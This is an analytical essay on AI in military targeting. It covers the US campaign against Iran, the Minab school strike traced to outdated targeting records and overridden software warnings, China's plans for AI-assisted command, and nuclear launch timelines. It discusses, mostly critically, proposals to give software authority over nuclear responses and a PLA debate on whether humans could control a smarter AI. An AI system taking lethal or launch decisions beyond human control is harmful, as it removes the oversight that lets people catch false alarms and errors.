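General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said at a briefing on 2 March that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, transcript). That is about one every 86 seconds. Central Command (CENTCOM) then published running totals. Phillips (2026) reported the first in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*, and the next two come from CENTCOM's *OPERATION EPIC FURY FACT SHEET THE FIRST 13 DAYS* (2026) and *OPERATION EPIC FURY FACT SHEET THE FIRST 29 DAYS* (2026). The last row is the total that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave for the whole campaign.

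| Day of the campaign | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | Over 1,700 | 350 |
| 13 | About 6,000 | 430 |
| 29 | Over 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 | 13,000 | 220 |

Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, found that the campaign hit more sites in its first days than other recent American or Israeli campaigns did in theirs, including Gaza, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Over the whole 38 days, though, the campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, fewer than the 429 a day that Israel struck in its first five weeks in Gaza.

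For most of the targets, the military had collected and processed the intelligence and made many of the decisions before the war started, so nobody had to make a decision every 86 seconds. Caine said the first strikes followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these particular targets. President Trump approved the operation at 3:38 p.m. in Washington on 27 February, more than nine hours before it began. Over 100 aircraft then took off in a single wave while ships launched Tomahawk cruise missiles.

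The daily averages fit this account, since the first day was the busiest and the rate then fell by about two thirds. If software had driven the pace by finding new targets, the rate would more likely have stayed high as more American aircraft flew over Iran. But the fall is only weak evidence, because a force may also hold back scarce long-range missiles after its first salvo.

### Targets found during the war

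Only the targets that American forces found after the fighting began could show whether the decision loop had become shorter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airstrikes Shift Deeper Inside Iran as US Gains Air Superiority* reports that on the fourth day Caine described a shift from large, deliberately planned attacks with long-range weapons to precision strikes by aircraft flying over Iran. This shift alone does not show that the loop was shorter, because an aircraft overhead can wait for a missile launcher to come out of hiding, but it can also bomb a building that was put on a target list years earlier.

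NTD's *US Warplanes Struck 200 Short-Notice Targets in Iran, Hegseth Says* reports a figure from a 31 March briefing. The 200 targets are less than 2% of the 11,000 struck in the first 30 days if the figure covers that whole period, but more than half of an average day's total if it covers one day. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Air Force, which had no such software, reported attacks on 156 time-sensitive and 686 dynamic targets in about a month, though the two wars may not have used the same definitions.

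Caine said that control of the air had helped to increase the number of these strikes. That makes the software's contribution harder to isolate, because an aircraft that can circle safely above a road shortens the loop even without the software. As with the Pentagon's new data links, only timing similar strikes with and without Maven would show how much it helped.

### What the software did

Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of the system rose by 89% from one month to the next and unclassified use by 38%. Peak daily use rose to roughly 45 times its earlier level, and on one day the system processed about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models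 read and write. That is equivalent to at least 80,000 heavy individual users of civilian AI, who each use up to 250,000 tokens a day by the article's estimate. Programs probably fed in much of the text automatically. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what this activity produced in Iran.

Accounts disagree about what the AI did on the first day. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Defense One (2026) likewise treats the chatbot as one part of a larger system. Caine described years of preparation, so the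 software more plausibly ranked known targets and matched them to weapons than found a thousand new ones overnight.

Officials have consistently said that humans make the decisions. A Central Command spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said AI helps soldiers make "smarter decisions faster". Stanley said a human always analyses the situation and adds context and "legal intent". He also said that people and machines both make mistakes, and that he wanted each to check the other. These statements describe a division of labour but don't show how much time people had to do their part.

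### The morning in Minab

Minab lies about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood inside the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The building belonged to the base until the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from the town. The school taught boys and girls in separate rooms, according to an Associated Press reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, though many reports call it a girls' school.

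The bombing of Iran began at about 9:45 a.m. local time on a Saturday, which is a school day there. When the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools were closing. A father who lived nearby fetched his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was coming. The man who had offered the lift heard the explosions ten minutes later.

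The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45. Just Security reported that between 170 and 264 pupils were present when three missiles hit the compound in quick succession. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings but couldn't establish how many missiles had hit the school. The same mistake at night would have destroyed an empty building, but Caine said the Americans attacked in daylight because of a "trigger event" carried out by Israel.

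Counts of the dead vary. Doctors at the local hospital estimated at least 108 bodies by the end of the day and thought that was too low. Iranian state media reported around 150 dead the day after the strike and 168 soon afterwards. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and Just Security give at least 165, Klare gives over 170, the Inquirer's March report gives at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes the Iranian figure as 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total.

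Airwars spent months checking names and identified 157 people killed: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff and five parents. It estimates the toll at between 157 and 168. This count is the most reliable because it is based on identified individuals, and it suggests that later reports mistook a total of 168 deaths for the number of children killed.

### How a school stayed on a target list

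An American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the change in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder. But the analyst's digital tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record, and the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

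The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed that label to Central Command, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Times report. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets didn't know the building was a school.

Several other checks could have caught the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the normal review just before an attack. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab) reports CNN's finding about warnings in the software. The Associated Press and The Decoder cover the other checks.

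| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Official target database | It never received the analyst's note from 2019 |
| No-strike list of schools, hospitals and similar sites | It was already out of date, and staff cuts then stopped the work of updating it |
| Vetting of the underlying intelligence, which is optional | Central Command reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether it asked for this step |
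| Software warnings that intelligence was old | Senior commanders went ahead anyway |
| Human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | It is unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images |

The five checks weren't independent, so they gave less protection than five independent checks would have. If each of five independent checks caught such a mistake 70% of the time, only about one mistake in 400 would get past them all. But a reviewer who opens a file labelled as a naval base and sees an old picture of a naval base has little reason to object, much as the Patriot crew in 2003 learned little by repeating their computer's own test. The software warning didn't depend on the label being right, because it concerned the age of the intelligence.

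### Old data, fewer staff and a rush

Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the strike on the school, and nearly every account includes it. The decision loop at Minab lasted about seven years if measured from the date of the imagery behind the strike. Even a fixed target can change in that time, because people can put a building to a new use. If one military site in 5,000 became civilian each year (an invented rate), a list of 1,000 targets with seven-year-old records would contain one or two civilian sites, so a list can be almost entirely right and still include a school.

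One former Pentagon official blamed commanders' use of the data on the Trump administration's cuts to staff who worked on reducing civilian harm, and on Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Hegseth had shrunk the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created in late 2022 at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, who began working there in 2024, said the cuts stopped the center's work on the no-strike list.

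A full staff might have found the school, since it appeared in public sources. Albergotti, citing Reuters, notes that these included an Iranian business listing. But Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date while he worked there, and the analyst's note had gone unused for years before the cuts. The cuts removed a chance to correct the error but didn't cause it. On 2 March Hegseth boasted that the campaign had "No stupid rules of engagement". The remark shows his attitude to restraint, but a rule against hitting schools wouldn't have stopped people who thought they were hitting a naval base.

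The evidence that haste contributed to the strike is stronger. Two of CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The sources are anonymous and may be protecting their own agencies. If they are right, a person at least had the chance to consider a warning about old data, and may have considered it and decided to proceed.

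The United States seems to have had time to check its targets, since it spent 30 days moving forces into the region before it attacked. Ten analysts working eight hours a day through that month would have had 2.4 hours for each of the first day's 1,000 targets. If planners already had all 13,000 eventual targets on the list, checking each for half an hour on the same schedule would have taken about 27 analysts, a small number for a campaign that used thousands of troops and two aircraft carriers.

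Finding analysts with the right skills may have been harder. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. But he saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

### Was the software to blame?

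Suspicion first fell on AI. Reports about Claude's part in the campaign appeared within days, and more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth asking how much the military had used AI in its strikes. Albergotti reported in Semafor on 18 March that people were responsible. Former officials and others familiar with the campaign told him that the base was a deliberate target, probably from a list compiled over decades, and that AI tools were mostly meant for unknown or moving targets. Officials had told the New York Times much the same a week earlier. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly gone to the coordinates it was given.

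In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished review. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, says Bloomberg's account described a "cascade of preventable failures" and reported that American officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. Military databases still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

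The two accounts agree that bad records put the building on the list, but they differ on what people did wrong. Semafor's main charge was that analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images and publicly available information, though it allowed that they might have found the school and failed to update the database. We now know that one analyst did see the change. The failure lay in what happened to the note afterwards, which points to the managers who ran unconnected databases for years and the commanders who ignored the warnings. "Human error" fairly describes both, but it suggests a careless individual at a screen.

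Semafor also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have searched the internet or compared images. That may be true of a system instructed to make those checks, but Central Command was already using Maven heavily when the school was hit. A program that reads the same database will repeat the database's label unless someone also gives it newer evidence and has it check whether the label is still correct.

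In CNN's account, the software produced the warning and people overrode it, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Experiments on people who defer to machine advice make it plausible that staff skipped a check because they assumed the computer had done it, but an investigator would need to show this before blaming overreliance on software.

Software could have contributed more indirectly, by increasing the number of strikes. If it lets a headquarters prepare three times as many strikes at the same error rate, there will be three times as many errors. Minab is a poor example of this, though, because any plan would probably have put a naval base close to the Strait of Hormuz on the first day's target list. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the strike with two earlier American ones in Afghanistan, a 2015 attack on a medical facility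 that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 attack in Kabul that killed ten civilians. The military made both mistakes while operating at a much slower pace.

### The inquiry

Within a week of the strike, two stages of routine damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. Analysts normally then carry out a third stage, in which they review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it.

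CNN's sources disagreed about why no third-stage assessment had been done. One said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim to have obliterated them, and the general in charge of the agency that wrote it later lost his job. A US official said instead that the Pentagon had appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate, and that this inquiry was supposed to replace the third stage. The official said the inquiry needed more time because the failures went back years.

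The investigating general submitted findings in April, and Central Command kept them. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". Meanwhile, according to CNN's sources, the command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews, although the details could have helped others who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake. Assessment, the last step of the kill chain, took far longer here than all the others.

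Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported new pressure from Congress on 13 July. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account, and Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, also expected a full report. The Pentagon had accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike less than a month after it happened. Trump at first blamed Iran for the school strike. About four months after it, he said, "I don't think it was us," and he later said that old intelligence or a mistake might have been the cause.

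In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeats this and adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it. In early December, Press TV's *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026) reported that a lawsuit over the strike had begun.

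The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. The closest it has come in public is Cooper's testimony that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

### Software that checks the list

The military changed its procedures without waiting to publish the findings. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises a September Bloomberg report that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

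These changes are also Palantir's practical answer to the criticism. By November the company was making civilian protection a selling point, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The pitch has some merit, since software can compare thousands of addresses with public maps much faster than people can. It would be more persuasive with figures for how many schools the new version finds and misses.

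Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an analyst may remove a school from one strike plan while the old label stays in the record that the next planner opens. Pentagon officials stress that the software doesn't select or remove targets by itself, which means someone has to act on each flag.

The number of flags looks manageable. At the earlier rate of one site in 5,000 changing use each year, about 18 of 13,000 targets with seven-year-old records would now be civilian. If the software caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would produce about 660 flags, about 15 of them correct. At half an hour per flag, two people working eight hours a day could check them all in about three weeks. However, they would have to stay attentive while clearing around 45 false alarms for every school or clinic correctly flagged. The software would also miss three or four civilian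 sites.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports this warning, because people approved the strike and may have had several opportunities to stop it. It is weaker evidence that targeting had become too fast for people to check, since the military had years to recheck the building. That risk is greater for targets found only minutes before a strike, such as a launcher.

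More warnings won't help much if commanders can bypass them as easily as they reportedly did in February. Central Command could make the software block a strike until a named officer has checked a recent image and recorded a reason for going ahead. The delay would do little harm when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for decades. Commanders would probably want an exception for launchers about to fire, and they would then have to stop staff from using it for other targets on a busy first day.

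## China's plan for "intelligentized" war

On 23 April 2026, a commentator in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), described the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing strikes. *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* (Liu, 2026) reports that the commentator thought the PLA had to turn AI into combat power quickly. The PLA already called this kind of war *zhinenghua*, usually translated as "intelligentized".

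### Three stages

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization as a sequence. Mechanization gave it tanks, aircraft and ships, informatization connects them through networks, and intelligentization adds AI. In a mechanized army, an artillery battery might wait for a scout's radio report. In an informatized one, it gets coordinates straight from a drone. In an intelligentized one, software would find the target in the drone's video and propose which battery should fire.

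China began automating command in 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai set up a pilot project in the missile force. Kania (2025) recounts in *Command Confrontation* that the early systems were fragmented and shared little data. The Gulf War and the air campaign over Kosovo led Chinese officers to study the American doctrine of network-centric warfare. The PLA later introduced a command platform that all its services could use. Its officers also saw that depending on networks makes a force vulnerable, so they invested in cyber attack and jamming.

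In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping told the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and to speed up intelligentization. The next Five-Year Plan called for "integrated development" of all three, so the stages overlap. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) notes that the PLA had published no official account of how it would fight an intelligentized war. Outsiders infer its plans from speeches, newspapers, journals and procurement notices.

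### When people can't keep up

The case for intelligentization starts from the networks built under informatization, which brought in more data than the PLA could easily process, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017). Software can sort the data and suggest responses, but an opponent with similar software also acts faster, and eventually events move too quickly for the staff to follow. Some Chinese military thinkers expect a battlefield "singularity", when human thought can no longer keep pace with the fighting. Commanders would then be on the loop, keeping ultimate authority but taking no part in most individual decisions. The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical 28-minute loop, in which the human decision took most of the time.

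Much of the PLA's enthusiasm came from AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The PLA held high-level seminars on what this meant for command, and one Chinese commentator likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. But both Go players can see the whole board, and they follow fixed rules. AlphaGo is good evidence that software can plan better than people once somebody has described the problem completely, but in war the enemy tries to prevent that.

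Whether people can keep up also depends on what they are deciding. Missile attacks became too fast for ship crews decades ago, which is why Aegis has an automatic mode. In an invasion of Taiwan, a war the PLA may have to fight, faster software could save a ship from a missile, but it would do little to shorten the crossing, which takes more than six hours at 15 knots over roughly 100 nautical miles.

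In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a PLA Daily article, Rong and Hu (2025) extend the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with humans. Hu designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. They expect AGI to react far faster than people. They argue that it would deter an enemy much less if it had no authority to fire weapons, but that giving it this authority would let machines decide who lives and dies. They conclude that AI must stay under human control, but leave open whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves.

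### Moving targets and inexperienced officers

The PLA wants speed partly because of how it plans to beat a modern opponent. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes "multi-domain precision warfare" as the PLA's core operational concept. The PLA would use AI to find weak points in the enemy's system of sensors, networks and headquarters, and then strike them. For example, it might not need to sink a fleet if it could disable the satellites and aircraft that find targets for the fleet.

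Many important targets move. An aircraft carrier, like a Scud launcher, can be 30 miles away an hour after a satellite spots it, so a slow staff would send its missiles to the wrong place. The PLA has therefore issued several tenders for software that combines data from different sensors to track ships.

Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA also sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weak officers. From 2015, Chinese military leaders, including Xi, complained of "five incapables", saying that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. China hasn't fought a war since 1979, so few of its officers have combat experience.

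Software that makes up for a poor officer has to be more reliable than software that helps a good officer work faster, because a good officer will catch many of the software's mistakes. It has to be right when the officer is wrong, and the officer has to recognise that it is right. If the software recommends an attack across an undefended bridge, an experienced major might wonder why nobody is defending it and send someone to look for mines, while an inexperienced one might approve the plan.

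The PLA has also tried to give its officers more practice. Kania describes realistic exercises against specialised opposing forces and new courses at the National Defense University. She thinks the progress since 2015 is real, although PLA writers still say the PLA has not fully solved the problem.

### What the PLA has built

Public evidence for Chinese command software ranges from equipment in service to unverified claims in research papers.

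| System | Purpose | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common command platform | Sharing orders and data across services | In service |
| War Skull | Recommending decisions, at first in war games | Reportedly moved into operational use |
| Military language model, 2023 | Planning and intelligence analysis | Reportedly in use by some units |
| Virtual commander, 2024 | Commanding forces in war games | Laboratory only |
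| DeepSeek scenario tool, 2025 | Assessing possible battles | Its developers' claim |
| Battalion command aid, 2026 | Picking out what matters in battlefield reports | One simulated landing; accounts differ on whether units use it |

Kania reports that War Skull has left the laboratory, citing the military university that developed it. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* is the source for the 2023 language model. Neither source gives much detail on how many units use the software or how much they rely on it.

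Researchers at the Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang built a virtual commander. They modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws, and gave it supreme command in large computer war games. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that they confined it to the laboratory. China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and only the Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the PLA, may mobilise them.

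In 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a conventional planning team would need 48 hours to do the same.

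Reuters couldn't verify this, and the comparison looks doubtful. A team that assessed 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would spend about 17 seconds on each, which is too little time for any staff to assess a battle properly. Either the team was doing something much shallower than planning, or the researchers had no real team to time. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) make the more modest claim that a planner built on a DeepSeek model planned tasks and followed instructions well in experiments.

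The battalion aid comes from a March 2026 paper by a team at the National University of Defense Technology. It uses language models to pick out the main dangers from incoming reports and to show commanders what they still don't know. The team compared it with five experts, averaging 12 years' experience, in a simulated beach landing. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that the PLA has deployed the aid and that it let a command team act 43% faster than before. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* says the aid is in testing and is 43% faster than experienced commanders.

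The deployment claim seems to rest on a statement that the team built the aid into a command platform that could support a battalion, which doesn't show that any battalion uses it. The 43% could mean either that a 20-minute loop fell to about 11 minutes or that the team made decisions at a 43% higher rate, which would cut the loop to 14 minutes. The 90% refers to finding or recalling relevant information, and doesn't show how often the resulting decisions were right.

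News reports on such papers deserve particular caution. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that in January 2024 the South China Morning Post completely misrepresented a paper from the journal that later published the battalion study. The newspaper had linked a military laboratory to the technology company Baidu, whose shares fell 11.5% in a day.

Procurement notices are better evidence of what the PLA wants. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another for software to predict how certain kinds of events would develop. Most of the requests they studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. A request doesn't show that anyone delivered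 the product. But the collection leaves out classified purchases, so the PLA could have more than these requests suggest.

### Doubts about the data

Chinese specialists are often more sceptical about military AI than headlines suggest. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to it. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still kept some of its data on paper. Others worried that the PLA had no recent combat data and that its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of a war. Several distrusted software that couldn't explain its recommendations, and most thought the United States was ahead.

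Some of these doubts are out of date, such as the belief that AI cannot reason beyond mathematical calculation. The shortage of data is harder to overcome, because a better model can't supply records of a war that China hasn't fought. Simulations can fill part of the gap, but they reflect their designers' assumptions about the enemy.

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, adds a political problem. By January 2026, Xi's purges had reached five of the six people he had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, including the last two with substantial operational experience. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report only what the leader wants to hear. If a brigade reports 90 vehicles ready when only 60 will start, planning software will assign it tasks that require 90.

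The leadership knows about false reporting, since its disciplinary rules of late 2025 forbid units to fake their readiness for war or invent exercise results. Lim points out that software working from radar or satellite images is much less exposed to false reports. The tools most at risk rely on reports about readiness and supplies, and these tools are also meant to help weak commanders.

### Who keeps control

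Officially, human commanders will keep the final decision. Lim counted 45 PLA Daily articles that said so in 2018 and 153 in 2025. That increase mostly reflects growing coverage of AI in command, since articles linking the two also roughly tripled. The count shows that the PLA has kept to this position in public, but it doesn't show how its officers would behave in a war.

Chinese military writing isn't uniform, either. The EurAsian Times (2026) quotes a Chinese argument that decision-making is "even evolving toward a 'human-out-of-the-loop' model". The Washington Times (2026) describes a text in which the military author Chai Shan expects uncrewed aircraft to fight in groups under AI decision-making systems. Both are forecasts, and neither shows that the PLA has given software such authority.

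The Party insists on controlling the armed forces itself, which gives it its own reason to keep machines subordinate. Kania thought in 2017 that this insistence could either discourage or encourage automation. Leaders who won't delegate to a colonel may not delegate to a program either. But senior PLA officers have also used networks for "skip-echelon command", directing distant units over the heads of the officers in between. Software that summarised every battalion's situation for a general would make this easier. The Party's insistence on control is therefore a good reason to doubt that it will give a machine independent authority, but it could still automate much of what junior officers do.

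Central control could also make the software less useful. In Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), Yi, a scholar at Schwarzman College, notes that effective use of AI requires decentralized decisions, which conflict with the PLA's command culture. Ukraine's drone units gained much of their speed by choosing their own targets. If a Chinese crew has to wait for approval from a distant headquarters, software that finds the target in seconds will save much less time.

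### Each side cites the other

American officials point to China as a reason to hurry. The US Army's training command said China was reducing human involvement in decisions to achieve "decision dominance", according to Inside Telecom's *Chinese Intelligentized Warfare Grows Stronger*. Reuters reported that officials also presented a plan to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025 as an answer to China's larger numbers.

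The Americans are right about China's ambition, since PLA tenders seek AI for sensing, targeting, planning and damage assessment. The evidence that Chinese command has become faster is much weaker, consisting mainly of developers' claims and simulations. No published figures show a PLA headquarters making quicker decisions in real operations. However, a Taiwanese academic told Military Times that China may already be ahead in AI for drone swarms.

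Chinese officials cite American speed both as a danger and as an example to follow. On 11 March 2026, when asked about reported American use of AI in Iran and Venezuela, the defence ministry warned that relying too heavily on AI in lethal decisions could weaken accountability. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, call the criticism hypocritical, given the PLA's own plans. The ministry could reply that it objects only to AI without human control, but outsiders can't check whether the PLA would keep that control in a war.

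The PLA Daily commentary on Iran rests on firmer evidence than the American claims about Chinese command, because American forces used Maven heavily in a real war. But the commentator's claim that the campaign had "validated" the strategic value of AI is too strong, because nobody has published a comparison of strikes with and without the software.

PLA researchers had earlier studied Deep Green closely. This American research project of the mid-2000s tried to generate courses of action and predict their effects. American analysts now study China's battalion decision aid in a similar way. In both cases, a research project can look like a capability the other side has or will soon have. An American planner can use a report that a Chinese battalion decides 43% faster to ask for faster software, and a Chinese planner can do the same with a report of about 1,000 targets in a day. Neither figure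 measures how long a commander takes to decide in a war. Either government could correct the other's estimate by publishing how long its headquarters take to decide, but this would also show an enemy how much time it has to act.

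## Nuclear warning and simulated crises: when both sides speed up

Governments rarely publish how long their commanders take to decide, but *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a detailed timetable for an American president's response to a nuclear attack. Blair, a former missile launch officer, assumed that Russian missiles would take about half an hour to arrive.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
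|---|---|
| 1 | An American infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4 to 9 | Staff notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
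| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult advisers |
| 17 to 20 | The president chooses an option, and the Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
| 20 to 27 | Crews check the order, unlock their missiles and fire them from silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has at most seven minutes to decide whether to launch, and radar confirms the attack only during that time. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best and adds that nobody can cancel the order afterwards. Missiles from submarines near the American coast could arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. In Blair's timetable, the steps before the president's deliberation take ten minutes and the steps after it take another ten, so unless staff hurried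 them, these missiles would arrive before all the American missiles had left their silos.

This deadline applies mainly to weapons that the attack could destroy on the ground. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have exploded. The Congressional Research Service points out that a president could delay the response, because submarines might survive and bombers could leave their bases early. If the president waited, the United States would lose many of its silo-based missiles, but it could still retaliate as long as someone with authority survived and the order got through.

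Speeding up the loop also has a different effect here. When the target is a launcher that may drive away, faster machines make human thought a larger share of the total delay. In a nuclear attack, the incoming missile's flight time sets the deadline, so any time saved on other steps can go to the president. If staff connected the call in two and a half minutes instead of five, the president's seven minutes would become nine and a half.

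### A "dead hand" for America

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) thought the United States was losing the few minutes it had left to respond to a nuclear attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the country, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact. They called this "attack-time compression" and considered three traditional responses. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, attack first when it saw an enemy preparing to strike, or station missiles close enough to its enemies to leave them equally short of time and push them to negotiate.

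Their fourth answer was an automated system that applied pre-authorization to nuclear war. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. Software would then detect an attack, choose the matching response, and direct the forces. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised this as giving AI control over the launch button.

Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI often fails and that a nuclear war, unlike Go, offers no chance to learn by playing repeatedly. They said they cared more about the shrinking time to respond than about any particular remedy. But they returned to the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024).

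O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that warnings about Russian weapons exaggerated the threat. Russia's new glide vehicle can evade missile defences, but on a long flight it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives more warning. Russia's nuclear torpedo cannot reach Strategic Command, which is inland in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles do endanger Washington, but they have done so for decades.

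That last point is weaker, since an old danger can still be serious. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles to escape detection all the way to their targets. However, the automated system couldn't respond to a missile that no sensor had detected either. It could respond only after the first explosions, and by then submarines and surviving commanders could respond as well, unless the strike had killed the leadership or cut its communications.

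O'Brien's other objection was that an enemy would feed false data to the sensors before a war and attack them once the war began. In an essay for CSIS, Johnson makes the related point that developers would have to train the software on simulations, because nobody has data from a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states.

The best argument for automation is that it might make nuclear threats more credible to an enemy. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments suggesting that it can, because it leaves people less control. But people would then also have less chance to stop a response to a false alarm.

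### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites signalled the launch of an American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether this was an attack. He thought a real first strike would use far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars had detected nothing, but it was too early for them to confirm or rule out an attack. Petrov reported a malfunction and waited. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected off high clouds.

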